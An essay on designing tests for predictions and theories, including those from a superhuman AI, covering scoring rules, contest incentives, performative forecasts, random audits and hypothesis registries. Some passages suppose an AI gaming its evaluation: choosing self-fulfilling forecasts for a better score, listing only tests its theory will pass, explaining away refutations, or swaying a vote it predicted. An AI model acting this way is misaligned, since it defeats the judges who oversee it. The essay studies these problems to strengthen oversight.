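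When no rival theory is available, organisers can compare predictors with a baseline forecaster who knows only how often the event usually happens. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, someone who says 10% every morning scores 0.09. A meteorologist who scores 0.08 there improves on that by only 11%. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, warns that dividing by a baseline's score on the same events can make a scoring rule improper. He concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores between tournaments whose events happen at different rates.

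Vague wording lets a predictor take credit for several different outcomes. Herodotus writes that the oracle at Delphi told King Croesus he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia. He attacked and ended up destroying his own empire. A modern theorist who predicts "serious unrest" in some country could point to a riot, a general strike, a mutiny, an assassination or an attempted coup. If each independently has a 30% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 83%.

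A resolution rule takes this choice away from the theorist if somebody else writes it and the theorist accepts it before the outcome is known. Organisers could test the wording by inventing several outcomes and asking a few people whether the prediction would have come true in each. If they disagree, or say yes to nearly every outcome, the prediction is too vague to use.

### Contests that pay only the winner

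A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, but a contest with a single prize rewards them for beating each other. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance and another thinks it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports 95% and the second still reports 90%, she wins if the event happens. By her own estimate, exaggerating raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%, although it worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.18.

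The second forecaster can reason the same way and report 99%. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analysed this kind of rivalry in 2007 and found that forecasters who care about their rank typically report probabilities more extreme than those they believe.

Witkowski and colleagues also proved that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy unless it picks the winner partly by chance. Without chance, a contest with a finite number of forecasters and outcomes can award the prize in only a finite number of ways. Forecasters can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one.

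Real contestants do plan around their rivals. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. MacKay, while leading his mathematics department's football contest, made his last few forecasts more cautious to protect his lead. He found that they almost matched the bookmakers' odds that his closest rival had been submitting.

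MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts in advance, which stops people from reacting to the standings. But it doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, which the forecasters who believed 80% and 90% had even though they reported at the same time. Paying everyone in proportion to their scores would remove it, but a single large prize attracts more attention.

Witkowski and colleagues suggest keeping the single prize and awarding it by a weighted lottery. With two forecasters, the first forecaster's chance of winning is:

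½ + (second forecaster's Brier score − first forecaster's Brier score) / 2

Against a rival who reports 90%, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and 49.4% if she reports 95%. Honesty now gives her the better chance, but a contest with one question becomes close to a coin toss. For longer contests, the proposal is to hold a separate lottery on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%. This version keeps forecasters honest only if learning about one event would not change their beliefs about the others.

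Exaggeration can help an organiser who averages the forecasts. Lichtendahl and colleagues showed in 2013 that, under one common model, the average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. But exaggeration makes a theory harder to test, because it hides what the theory implies.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In October 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended a call with investors by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that people had bet $84,000 on which words would come up during the call. Because the rule for settling the bets was clear, Armstrong knew exactly how to determine their outcome.

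Others have manipulated the outcomes they bet on for profit. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied bets on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over a five-minute period. After the betting site Polymarket introduced these bets in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on a major Bitcoin exchange jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. Part of the price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, as one would expect if traders were pushing the price instead of reacting to news.

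Dai and colleagues studied the periods with the most unusual last-second trading. When that trading went against a side that the betting market had given at least a 90% chance, the favoured side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. They identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators. Together, these accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods over two months. They picked the accounts by their profits, so some of the owners may only have been lucky.

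In August, Polymarket began settling the bets on an average price, which it soon calculated over the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price for ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much as before, and the unusual trading largely disappeared. Its disappearance is better evidence of manipulation than the profits are, because bettors who had just been lucky would have had no reason to change how they traded.

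A forecaster can also change the outcome just by publishing a forecast that people act on. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction*. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that uses an AI to forecast whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability *p*, the actual probability of a run becomes:

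p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

For several possible forecasts, the formula gives these results:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Only 10%, 60% and 90% are honest forecasts, because only they match the chance of a bank run once they are published. The Brier score treats 10% and 90% as equally good, although publishing 90% probably ruins the bank. Publishing 100% gets the best score, even though it is inaccurate, because it makes a run almost certain. A forecaster could choose it just to get a good score, without wanting the bank to fail.

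Switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper rule has cases where only one forecast is honest but a different one scores better. For yes-or-no questions, they could design a rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes, if the forecaster's influence on the outcome is limited. But such a rule has to penalize the same error enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can provide such a guarantee.

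Checking calibration doesn't solve this problem either. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that forecasts that influence outcomes can be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation in those outcomes. Suppose a currency always collapses when a trusted forecaster gives collapse a 100% chance, never collapses when the forecaster says 0%, and collapses half the time when the forecaster says 50%. The forecaster could be perfectly calibrated by always saying 50%, or never wrong by always saying 100%, without knowing any economics.

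The simplest remedy is to seal the forecasts until the outcome is known. Readers then can't react to them, but they also can't use them to make decisions. Sealing also doesn't stop forecasters from interfering directly with the outcome, as the Bitcoin traders did. CASP avoids both problems because no prediction can change a protein's shape.

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a warning about rising Covid cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. At the extreme, no single forecast can be right. The forecaster can still correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, but, as with other conditional forecasts, organisers can check only the prediction for the policy the government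 chooses.

### Questions that nobody will check

An expert can have a reason to misreport predictions when some of them will go unchecked. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, adapted here to medicine. A hospital asks an adviser about two treatments for a patient. The adviser knows that the first has a 50% chance of working and the second 25%. The hospital will use whichever treatment the adviser rates higher. It will score only the forecast for that treatment, using the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to the actual outcome.

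An honest adviser expects a score of ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the adviser claims that the better treatment has only a 20% chance of success, the hospital chooses the worse one. The adviser's honest forecast of 25% for the worse treatment has an expected score of −0.56, which is higher because that treatment's result is easier to predict. The false forecast doesn't lower the adviser's score, since nobody tries the better treatment.

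An honest predictor can also be less reliable on questions that go unchecked, because those tend to be harder or less familiar. For example, AI models ranked battery electrolytes well by conductivity but not by voltage range. Someone who had seen only the conductivity results might have trusted the models on voltage too.

Checking a random sample of answers helps in both cases. Suppose a predictor answers 1,000 questions and the organisers check 50 at random. If 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the chance that none of them is in the sample is about 0.5%. If all 50 are right, the organisers can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the full set is wrong. The predictor has no reason to take more care over some answers than others, because any of them might be checked. If the organisers had checked the 50 most convenient questions instead, a perfect result would be weak evidence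 about the other 950.

Random checks are less useful for catching rare, serious mistakes. If only one of the 1,000 answers is wrong, it has a 5% chance of being in the sample.

The same idea works for questions that are expensive to check, since organisers can pay for a few experiments chosen at random. In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues showed that a decision maker can keep an adviser honest about every option by giving each one some chance of being chosen. The hospital would then sometimes have to use the worse treatment. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to this when an option is bad enough, and that very small probabilities would require a huge number of trials.

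Hudson instead proposes having two advisers compete, with each one's score reduced by the other's. Neither then gains an advantage by steering the hospital towards a more predictable treatment, because both are scored on the same treatment. His main proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. The basic version also does not score forecasts for the unused treatment, so the advisers have little reason to make them accurate.

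Random selection can't help with questions that have no checkable answer, such as how the twentieth century would have gone without the First World War. If a predictor correctly answers fifty questions drawn from a checkable set, that is evidence about how well it would answer the rest of the set. Applying the result to other questions requires a separate reason to think the predictor is equally good at them. Organisers could mix checkable and uncheckable questions, which might encourage a predictor to take equal care over both, but they still couldn't find out whether the uncheckable answers were right.

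## Which designs could check theories from a superhuman AI?

Many of an AI's predictions go unchecked because nobody has run the right experiment. This is a serious problem if the AI is *superhuman*, meaning that human judges can't reliably evaluate its theories by reading them. The judges must then rely almost entirely on test results.

### A shortage of tests

In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary research happens to test an AI's theories. Their system, Theorizer, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 2,856 theories about AI research. A theory usually contained one or two laws, such as "X increases Y", and stated the conditions under which they should hold. The researchers told Theorizer to aim for accuracy in some theories and novelty in others. It wrote some of each kind from the model's memory alone and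 the rest with up to 100 relevant papers to draw on.

A language model then derived about five predictions from each law and specified what kind of experiment would count as a real test of each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the predictions with 4,554 papers published between July and December 2025, after the papers that Theorizer could draw on. It classified each paper as supporting a prediction, contradicting it or having no bearing on it.

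| How Theorizer wrote the laws | Laws with any relevant evidence | Predictions with any relevant evidence | Support when tested | GPT-4.1's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, from memory | 45% | 20% | 88% | 79% |
| For accuracy, with papers | 51% | 24% | 90% | 83% |
| For novelty, from memory | 4% | 1% | 34% | 67% |
| For novelty, with papers | 16% | 6% | 61% | 76% |

Within six months, some evidence had appeared about roughly half of the safer laws, but about very few of the novel ones. The 34% in the third row comes from only 34 laws, so chance could move it by about 16 percentage points in either direction.

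The high support for the safer laws is only limited evidence for them. Researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones, as Jansen and colleagues point out, and a grader will usually find support for a law that most of the field already believes. It would help to know how the same grader treats reversed laws. If it found plenty of support for both "X increases Y" and "X decreases Y", it would be too lenient.

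GPT-4.1 was most overconfident about the laws that researchers had tested least. Judges who relied on its confidence would have trusted the novel laws almost as much as the safe ones. Jansen and colleagues caution that part of the mismatch may arise because so few of the novel predictions were tested.

AI research is probably one of the easiest fields in which to check a superhuman AI's theories, because many of its experiments need only a computer and most of its papers are free to download. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chemistry, a Google DeepMind program called GNoME that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. When its developers published their results, other researchers had independently made 736 of those structures, or about one in 3,000.

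### Where the outcomes could come from

The main designs differ in how many outcomes they supply and in whether anyone can choose outcomes that bear on a particular theory.

| Design | Supply of outcomes | Delay | Cost | How much of a theory it can test | Need for human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest like CASP | About 80 targets a round | Months | Low, because laboratories were doing the experiments anyway | Only what the hidden results happen to cover | Low for scoring, higher for unusual targets |
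| Forecasting tournament | Hundreds of questions every two weeks | Days to decades | Low | Only its consequences for events that people can settle publicly | Moderate, mostly in writing questions |
| Preregistered experiment | Usually one study at a time | Months to years | Often high | Any claim that an affordable study can test | High, in designing the study and checking it against the plan |
| Experiment commissioned on demand | Thousands a round in a few fields | Weeks to months | About $200 for each protein in one large competition | Any claim within reach of the laboratory's machines | High in choosing experiments, lower in running them |

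CASP and forecasting tournaments use outcomes that would have occurred anyway, so nobody chose those outcomes to test the theory in question. For example, a thousand more hidden protein structures wouldn't help biologists decide between the energy-landscape and foldon accounts of folding. Someone who can commission an experiment can choose one for which the theory and its best rival predict different results.

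### Experiments on demand

The largest recent attempt to provide experiments on demand is a protein-design competition that Anthropic is running with Adaptyv, which has an automated protein-testing laboratory. Between 28 September and 31 October 2026, entrants designed proteins in five challenges, each lasting about a week, for targets connected with a disease or biological mechanism. The two companies committed over $1 million to test more than 5,000 designs, or roughly $200 each. They planned to finish the tests by the end of November and publish the results, including the failures, on 15 December.

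Every submitted design is in effect a prediction that a certain protein will do a certain job. Even with that budget, the laboratory can't test every entry. About 30 selected teams get up to 15 tests each per challenge, or about 2,250 in all, and everyone else competes for the remaining tests. *Crowdsourced Protein Design* reports that an earlier Adaptyv competition, in 2024, drew over 1,800 designs for proteins that bind to EGFR, a cancer-related target, and that the laboratory tested 601 of them.

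A Claude-based program helps choose which of the 2026 designs to test, and the sponsors will publish how it works only after the competition. This could make the results hard to interpret. If 30% of the tested designs work, nobody will know whether the rejected ones would have done worse. If the program favours designs that resemble its own, entrants who use Claude will have an advantage. Testing a few hundred randomly chosen rejected designs would answer both questions for well under a tenth of the budget.

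For an earlier comparison of Claude models, Adaptyv received designs without being told which model had made each one. The laboratory produced 95% of the designed proteins. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) describes giving Claude one set of general instructions, which contained the working knowledge of a design project but no binding site, starting structure or sequence. Claude also had a computing budget of up to $10,000 per target, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026).

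A successful design shows skill, but not whether the designer understands why the protein binds. Commissioned experiments can test that too. If a model's explanation is that its protein binds mainly through one amino acid, changing that amino acid should ruin the binding, while similar changes elsewhere should make little difference. Testing 20 altered versions at $200 each would cost about $4,000.

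Other laboratories could supply more experiments. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed 36,000 experiments over six months to find cheaper ways of making proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots ran them. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40% reduction in cost. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a shared laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University with over 80 major instruments, where software translates requests in ordinary language into instructions for the machines.

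These projects are good evidence that robots can run many experiments, but the GPT-5 project was a search for a better recipe. Trying thousands of recipes and keeping the best is a sensible way to cut costs, but it doesn't require predicting which will win. GPT-5 also interpreted the data and proposed the next hypothesis. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Chalmers University of Technology, where an AI system studying brewer's yeast recommends experiments and evaluates the results. This is efficient for research, but a test of the AI's theories needs someone else to evaluate the results.

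These laboratories also cover a narrow range of science. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, mentions round-the-clock work on batteries and cancer therapies. Robots cannot run commissioned experiments on galaxies or national economies. Even within chemistry, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) stresses that people still set the goals, supply the tools and decide whether a procedure is scientifically meaningful. Bisht and colleagues add that trying to make a new material can take months, and that someone must then interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

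### An audit of KOSMOS

KOSMOS is an AI system that reads papers, analyses data and proposes hypotheses on its own. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked three of its hypotheses about how cells and patients respond to radiation. They compared the genes KOSMOS had chosen with thousands of random sets of genes, because random sets can often predict medical outcomes too.

| KOSMOS's claim | Data | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict |
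|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-damage genes predict how strongly cells react to radiation | 4 cell lines | 76% | Refuted |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 breast-cancer cell lines | 34% | Not supported |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | The same 16 cell lines | 0.4% | Supported |
| Twelve genes predict whose prostate cancer returns first | 248 patients | 1.7% for ranking patients, 37% for size of effect | Uncertain |

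The second and third rows give the two halves of one hypothesis. In the last row, using the twelve genes to predict which of two patients would relapse sooner gave the right answer about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

"Refuted" seems too strong for the first claim. Four cell lines can appear in only 24 orders, so even a perfect match would turn up by chance one time in 24. The data could do little to confirm or refute the hypothesis.

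"Supported" may also be too strong for CDO1, because Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data that KOSMOS had already analysed. Of the 10,000 random genes they tried, about 39 matched the data at least as well as CDO1. If KOSMOS searched the data for a gene that fitted, it was bound to find one that fitted this well, and checking the fit again adds little evidence. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that new data would have been better. The claim specifies a single gene and the direction of its effect, so a laboratory could test it on a new set of cell lines without making many further choices.

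### A registry for AI hypotheses

A dated record would have shown whether KOSMOS named CDO1 before or after it looked at the data, and how many other genes it had considered. Bisht and colleagues propose that AI scientists register every hypothesis in a central, machine-readable repository before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. Human researchers dislike the extra paperwork, but an AI system can register a hypothesis with one automatic request, so anyone who left out that step would have done so on purpose.

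If an AI tests 200 hypotheses at the usual 5% level and announces 12 successes, chance alone would produce about 10, but only someone who can see all 200 in the registry will know that. The failures could also be useful, because journals seldom publish them and future models could learn from them.

A registry can still let an AI explore. Vaccaro argues that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the work as exploration, and that they can register plans to estimate a quantity as well as plans to test a hypothesis.

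Making sure that an AI follows its registered plan is harder. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a project that posted each plan as a dated file in a public code repository before running the pilot experiment. The project also tried to use software to check an AI agent's actions against these plans in real time, but could not get the check to work.

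Laboratories might be able to enforce registration more easily. If an outside laboratory refuses to run an experiment without a registration number, the AI can't get the result without registering. It could still test ideas in private simulations, so the requirement would work best where simulations are poor substitutes for real experiments. Bisht and colleagues admit that getting everyone to use one repository would be difficult, and a single laboratory willing to run unregistered work would weaken the system.

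### Forecasts before the experiment

Registration records what the theory predicted, but not what everybody else expected. In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed collecting experts' forecasts of a study's results before anyone knows them. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, which grew out of this idea, researchers describe a planned study and experts predict what it will find. Afterwards, nobody can plausibly claim to have known the answer all along, and a null result becomes interesting if most experts had expected a large effect.

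Suppose an AI's theory implies that a new kind of reminder will raise vaccination rates by 5 percentage points. Experts' forecasts average 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the trial finds 5, the result is 2 standard deviations above the experts' average forecast ((5 − 2)/1.5 = 2). If the experts had also expected about 5, we would have learned little about the theory from the same result.

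For theories from a superhuman AI, the most accurate available forecaster who hasn't seen the theory may be a better comparison than human experts. That forecaster may be another AI. An AI that forecasts better than any person could repeatedly surprise the experts while publishing a false theory, because its predictions need not come from the theory. If the other forecaster expected the same result, the theory deserves little credit, however surprised the experts were. Such forecasts would be inexpensive to collect, and *Science Prediction Universe* found that current models have some ability to predict unpublished laboratory results.

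### Random audits

Since nobody can afford to test every prediction, judges could test a random sample. If a share *q* of all the predictions are false, the chance that 50 random checks find no failure is:

(1 − q)⁵⁰

This falls to 5% when *q* is about 5.8%, which gives the earlier 95% confidence limit of about 6% after 50 clean checks. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of checks, using the protein competition's rough price of $200 a test.

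| Random checks, all successful | Failure rate is probably below | Cost at $200 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $2,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | $10,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $20,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $600,000 |

A random audit needs about the same number of checks however many predictions the AI has made. Fifty checks measure the accuracy of a million predictions about as precisely as that of a thousand, which makes random audits attractive for an AI that produces theories in bulk.

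Real audits will seldom produce perfect scores, because experiments go wrong. If a laboratory's tests wrongly contradict true predictions 5% of the time, an AI that is always right would pass all 50 checks only about 8% of the time. Judges should therefore expect a few failures and repeat the experiments that produced them. If three of the 50 predictions failed again on repetition, the AI's true failure rate could be as high as about 15%.

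An audit of this kind estimates the failure rate for the whole set of predictions. If an AI has written 200 theories with five predictions each, a failure rate of 6% means that 60 of the 1,000 predictions are false. Those 60 could be spread over 60 theories with one mistake each, or they could be every prediction of 12 theories. The audit can't distinguish these cases, because its 50 checks cover at most 50 of the 200 theories.

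To judge one theory, judges have to sample from that theory's own predictions. If five out of five sampled predictions succeed, the theory's failure rate could still be as high as 45%. A theory with thousands of consequences allows a larger sample, but any competent forecaster might expect most of them. Judges would do better to draw a separate sample from the predictions that rival theories reject.

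A good result also does not carry over to other kinds of prediction. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) similarly warns that motives inferred from an AI's choices may not hold outside the contexts and prompts researchers have tried.

### Choosing tests for a theory nobody can follow

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that an AI identify observations that would come out differently under competing explanations. But an AI could help its own theory succeed by listing only the tests it expects the theory to pass. The judges can't easily add to the list, because they would have to understand the theory to work out what else it implies.

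The AI could instead write its theory as a computer program that takes a description of any experiment and returns a prediction. Judges could then test it on any experiment they chose. But like CASP's assessors with AlphaFold, they would have a program that may predict correctly without explaining anything.

Other AI models could invent rival theories and look for the weak points, but they may not provide much variety. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies about a hundred scientific papers and asked each model for new hypotheses. For papers on materials, ten hypotheses from a single model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas. Taking one from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6. For papers on biology, the figure rose from 2.6 to 3.1. If none of the models tends to think of the true explanation, adding more models may not help.

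We also have reason not to let an AI decide whether its own theory has survived a test. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 25,000 runs by scientific AI agents, which found that the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their beliefs after a refutation only 26% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a better reasoner could also be better at explaining away a failed test.

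The most promising approach is probably to have less capable readers derive the predictions, and to combine this with registration, random choice and an outside laboratory. A test might go like this:

1. The AI registers its theory. People who haven't read it list 1,000 yes-or-no experiments that a laboratory could run.
2. A group of weaker AI models reads the theory and predicts all 1,000 results. A matched group predicts them without the theory.
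3. The organisers find the experiments on which the two groups disagree, and pick 50 of them at random.
4. An outside laboratory runs the 50 experiments without knowing what either group predicted.
5. A program counts how often each group was right.

None of these steps requires a person to understand the theory. If reading the theory did not help, the readers would win at most half of the disagreements on average, and their chance of winning 35 or more out of 50 would be about 0.3%. At $200 per experiment, the laboratory work would cost $10,000.

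As in any test with independent readers, the readers may predict badly from a true theory that is too hard for them, or predict well from a false one that contains useful rules of thumb. Trying models of different ability levels would help with the first problem. If all the readers are versions of the AI that wrote the theory, they might also recognise its style and guess what it would have predicted. And if the two groups hardly ever disagree, the theory adds little to what the models already expected about those experiments, so the experiments can't test it well.

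### Claims beyond the reach of any design

Some theories are mainly about the distant future. Suppose an AI claims that a common food additive will cause dementia after 40 years. Judges could ask for earlier signs, such as a certain kind of damage in brain cells within five years. The absence of that damage would count against the theory. If the damage does appear, a rival may still argue that the brain repairs it later, and judges would have to wait the remaining 35 years to find out who is right.

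Nobody can rerun a unique event such as the start of the First World War, but theories about the past can predict evidence that nobody has found yet. If an AI says that a particular minister secretly pressed for war, his sealed letters should show it when the archive opens. Like CASP's hidden structures, the letters already exist and the AI hasn't seen them. The supply of such evidence is small and can't be increased, and letters can't show whether the war would have started without him.

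For some dangerous theories, the decisive experiment would cause the disaster they predict. If an AI says that a certain change to a virus would start a pandemic, no responsible person will make the virus to find out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* includes safety, ethics and proportionate cost in judging whether a hypothesis is testable. Researchers can sometimes test a harmless part of the claim, such as whether a single viral protein sticks to human cells, but the most important part may be how the virus's components behave together.

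Simulation is the usual substitute. The software in Carnegie Mellon's laboratory simulates an experiment to check for hazards before the robots begin. But a simulation is built on accepted science, so it can't settle whether a theory that contradicts that science is right. This limitation matters most for a superhuman AI, because its most valuable theories may be those that overturn the simulation's assumptions.

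Claims that something is safe are also hard to test. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a few demonstrations can't show how common rare hazards are. To be 95% confident that a procedure causes an accident less than once in 10,000 uses, someone would have to carry it out about 30,000 times without an accident. If each accident could kill thousands of people, even that rate might be far too high, and the trials would be unacceptable.

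No outcome can show whether a claim about values is correct. An AI might argue that a country should accept slower growth in return for less inequality. Experiments and forecasts can test how a policy would affect growth and inequality, but no measurement shows how much growth is worth giving up to reduce inequality. The AI could predict that most people would agree with it after a month of careful discussion, and organisers could hold the discussion and count the votes. A majority would confirm the prediction but wouldn't show that the AI's claim was correct, because most people can be wrong. A very persuasive AI could also create the majority by taking part in the discussion.
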